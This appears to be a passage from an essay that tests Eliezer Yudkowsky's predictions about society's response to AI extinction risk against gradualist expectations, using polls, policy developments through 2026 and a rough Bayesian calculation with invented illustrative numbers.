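Yudkowsky was right that people would still be arguing, but he deserves little credit for this because the gradualists expected it too. He was partly right about eminent people. In 2023, LeCun behaved almost exactly as Yudkowsky had said such people would. But by late 2026 the chief executives of two leading AI companies were asking for a slowdown, and a prime minister was warning about AI that improves itself. By then, people who called for action had far less reason to fear looking foolish than Yudkowsky had expected.

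Yudkowsky was mostly wrong about public fear. ChatGPT and the break-ins were real developments in AI, and most people were concerned about extinction when pollsters raised the possibility. Films did have some influence. An American truck driver told the Los Angeles Times that people relate to *The Terminator*, but his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Yudkowsky was more accurate about what people fear, since many worry more about misuse or jobs than about losing control of AI. Those dangers matter too, but measures against them won't necessarily reduce the risk of losing control.

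The gradualists were right that AI would become a political issue without a catastrophe, and that developers would become more cautious after small failures. They can't yet say that governments have responded adequately. By early December 2026 the United States had shown that it could block a model, and several governments had asked for more, but no international rule limited how powerful an AI anyone could build. American policy had weakened before it strengthened, and the European Union had postponed its requirements for high-risk systems.

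These results are only weak evidence for the gradualists, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose company heads were 50% likely to ask for a slowdown if the gradualists were right and 20% likely if Yudkowsky was. Their requests would then favour the gradualists by 2.5 to 1. Suppose also that continued dispute was 95% likely on his view and 80% likely on theirs, and that the absence of binding international limits was 90% likely on his view and 60% likely on theirs. If the results are treated as independent, the overall ratio is 2.5 × (80/95) × (60/90), or about 1.4 to 1 in the gradualists' favour. Someone who started out 50% confident in the gradualists would end up 58% confident.

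Since 2022, attention to AI seems to have grown most after particular events, such as the release of ChatGPT and the hacking of Hugging Face, rather than in step with the steady rise in capability. Smooth progress can therefore change opinion suddenly, which weakens the claim that only a discontinuous jump in capability could alarm people. But these changes in opinion did not by themselves produce an agreed plan.

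### Limits of the test

The record can't settle the response claim, because nobody has observed a point of no return. If that point is ten years away, governments that seem slow in 2026 may still act in time. If it is very close, or has passed and is hard to recognise, as in Kokotajlo's comparison with a mutiny, even the most encouraging events of 2026 would have come too late. And if AGI is still far off, Yudkowsky's predictions about the very last years before it have not yet been properly tested.

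The evidence also comes from only one history, and nobody can rerun these four years with a jump in capability to see whether people would have done more. Another American president might have written binding rules in 2025, or might have ignored the break-ins altogether. The polls are nearly all American, although China's response may matter just as much.

The public learned about AI from campaigners' warnings throughout this period, as well as by watching it improve. John Sherman, a television producer in Baltimore, knew nothing about AI until he came across an article that Yudkowsky wrote for Time magazine in 2023, according to Transformer. He went on to run a nonprofit that explains the risk of extinction to the public. Yudkowsky and Soares, after years of treating mass persuasion as a distraction, wrote a popular book and met Bernie Sanders in February 2026. On the other side, a network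 of political committees backed by AI investors and executives has reported raising more than $75 million.

Nobody knows how much opinion would have changed from the evidence alone, without people raising the alarm. Raising the alarm can also have unwanted effects. Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of superintelligence, for example, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. If Yudkowsky's essay persuaded people to speak up before there was a fire alarm, it may have helped make some of its own predictions false.
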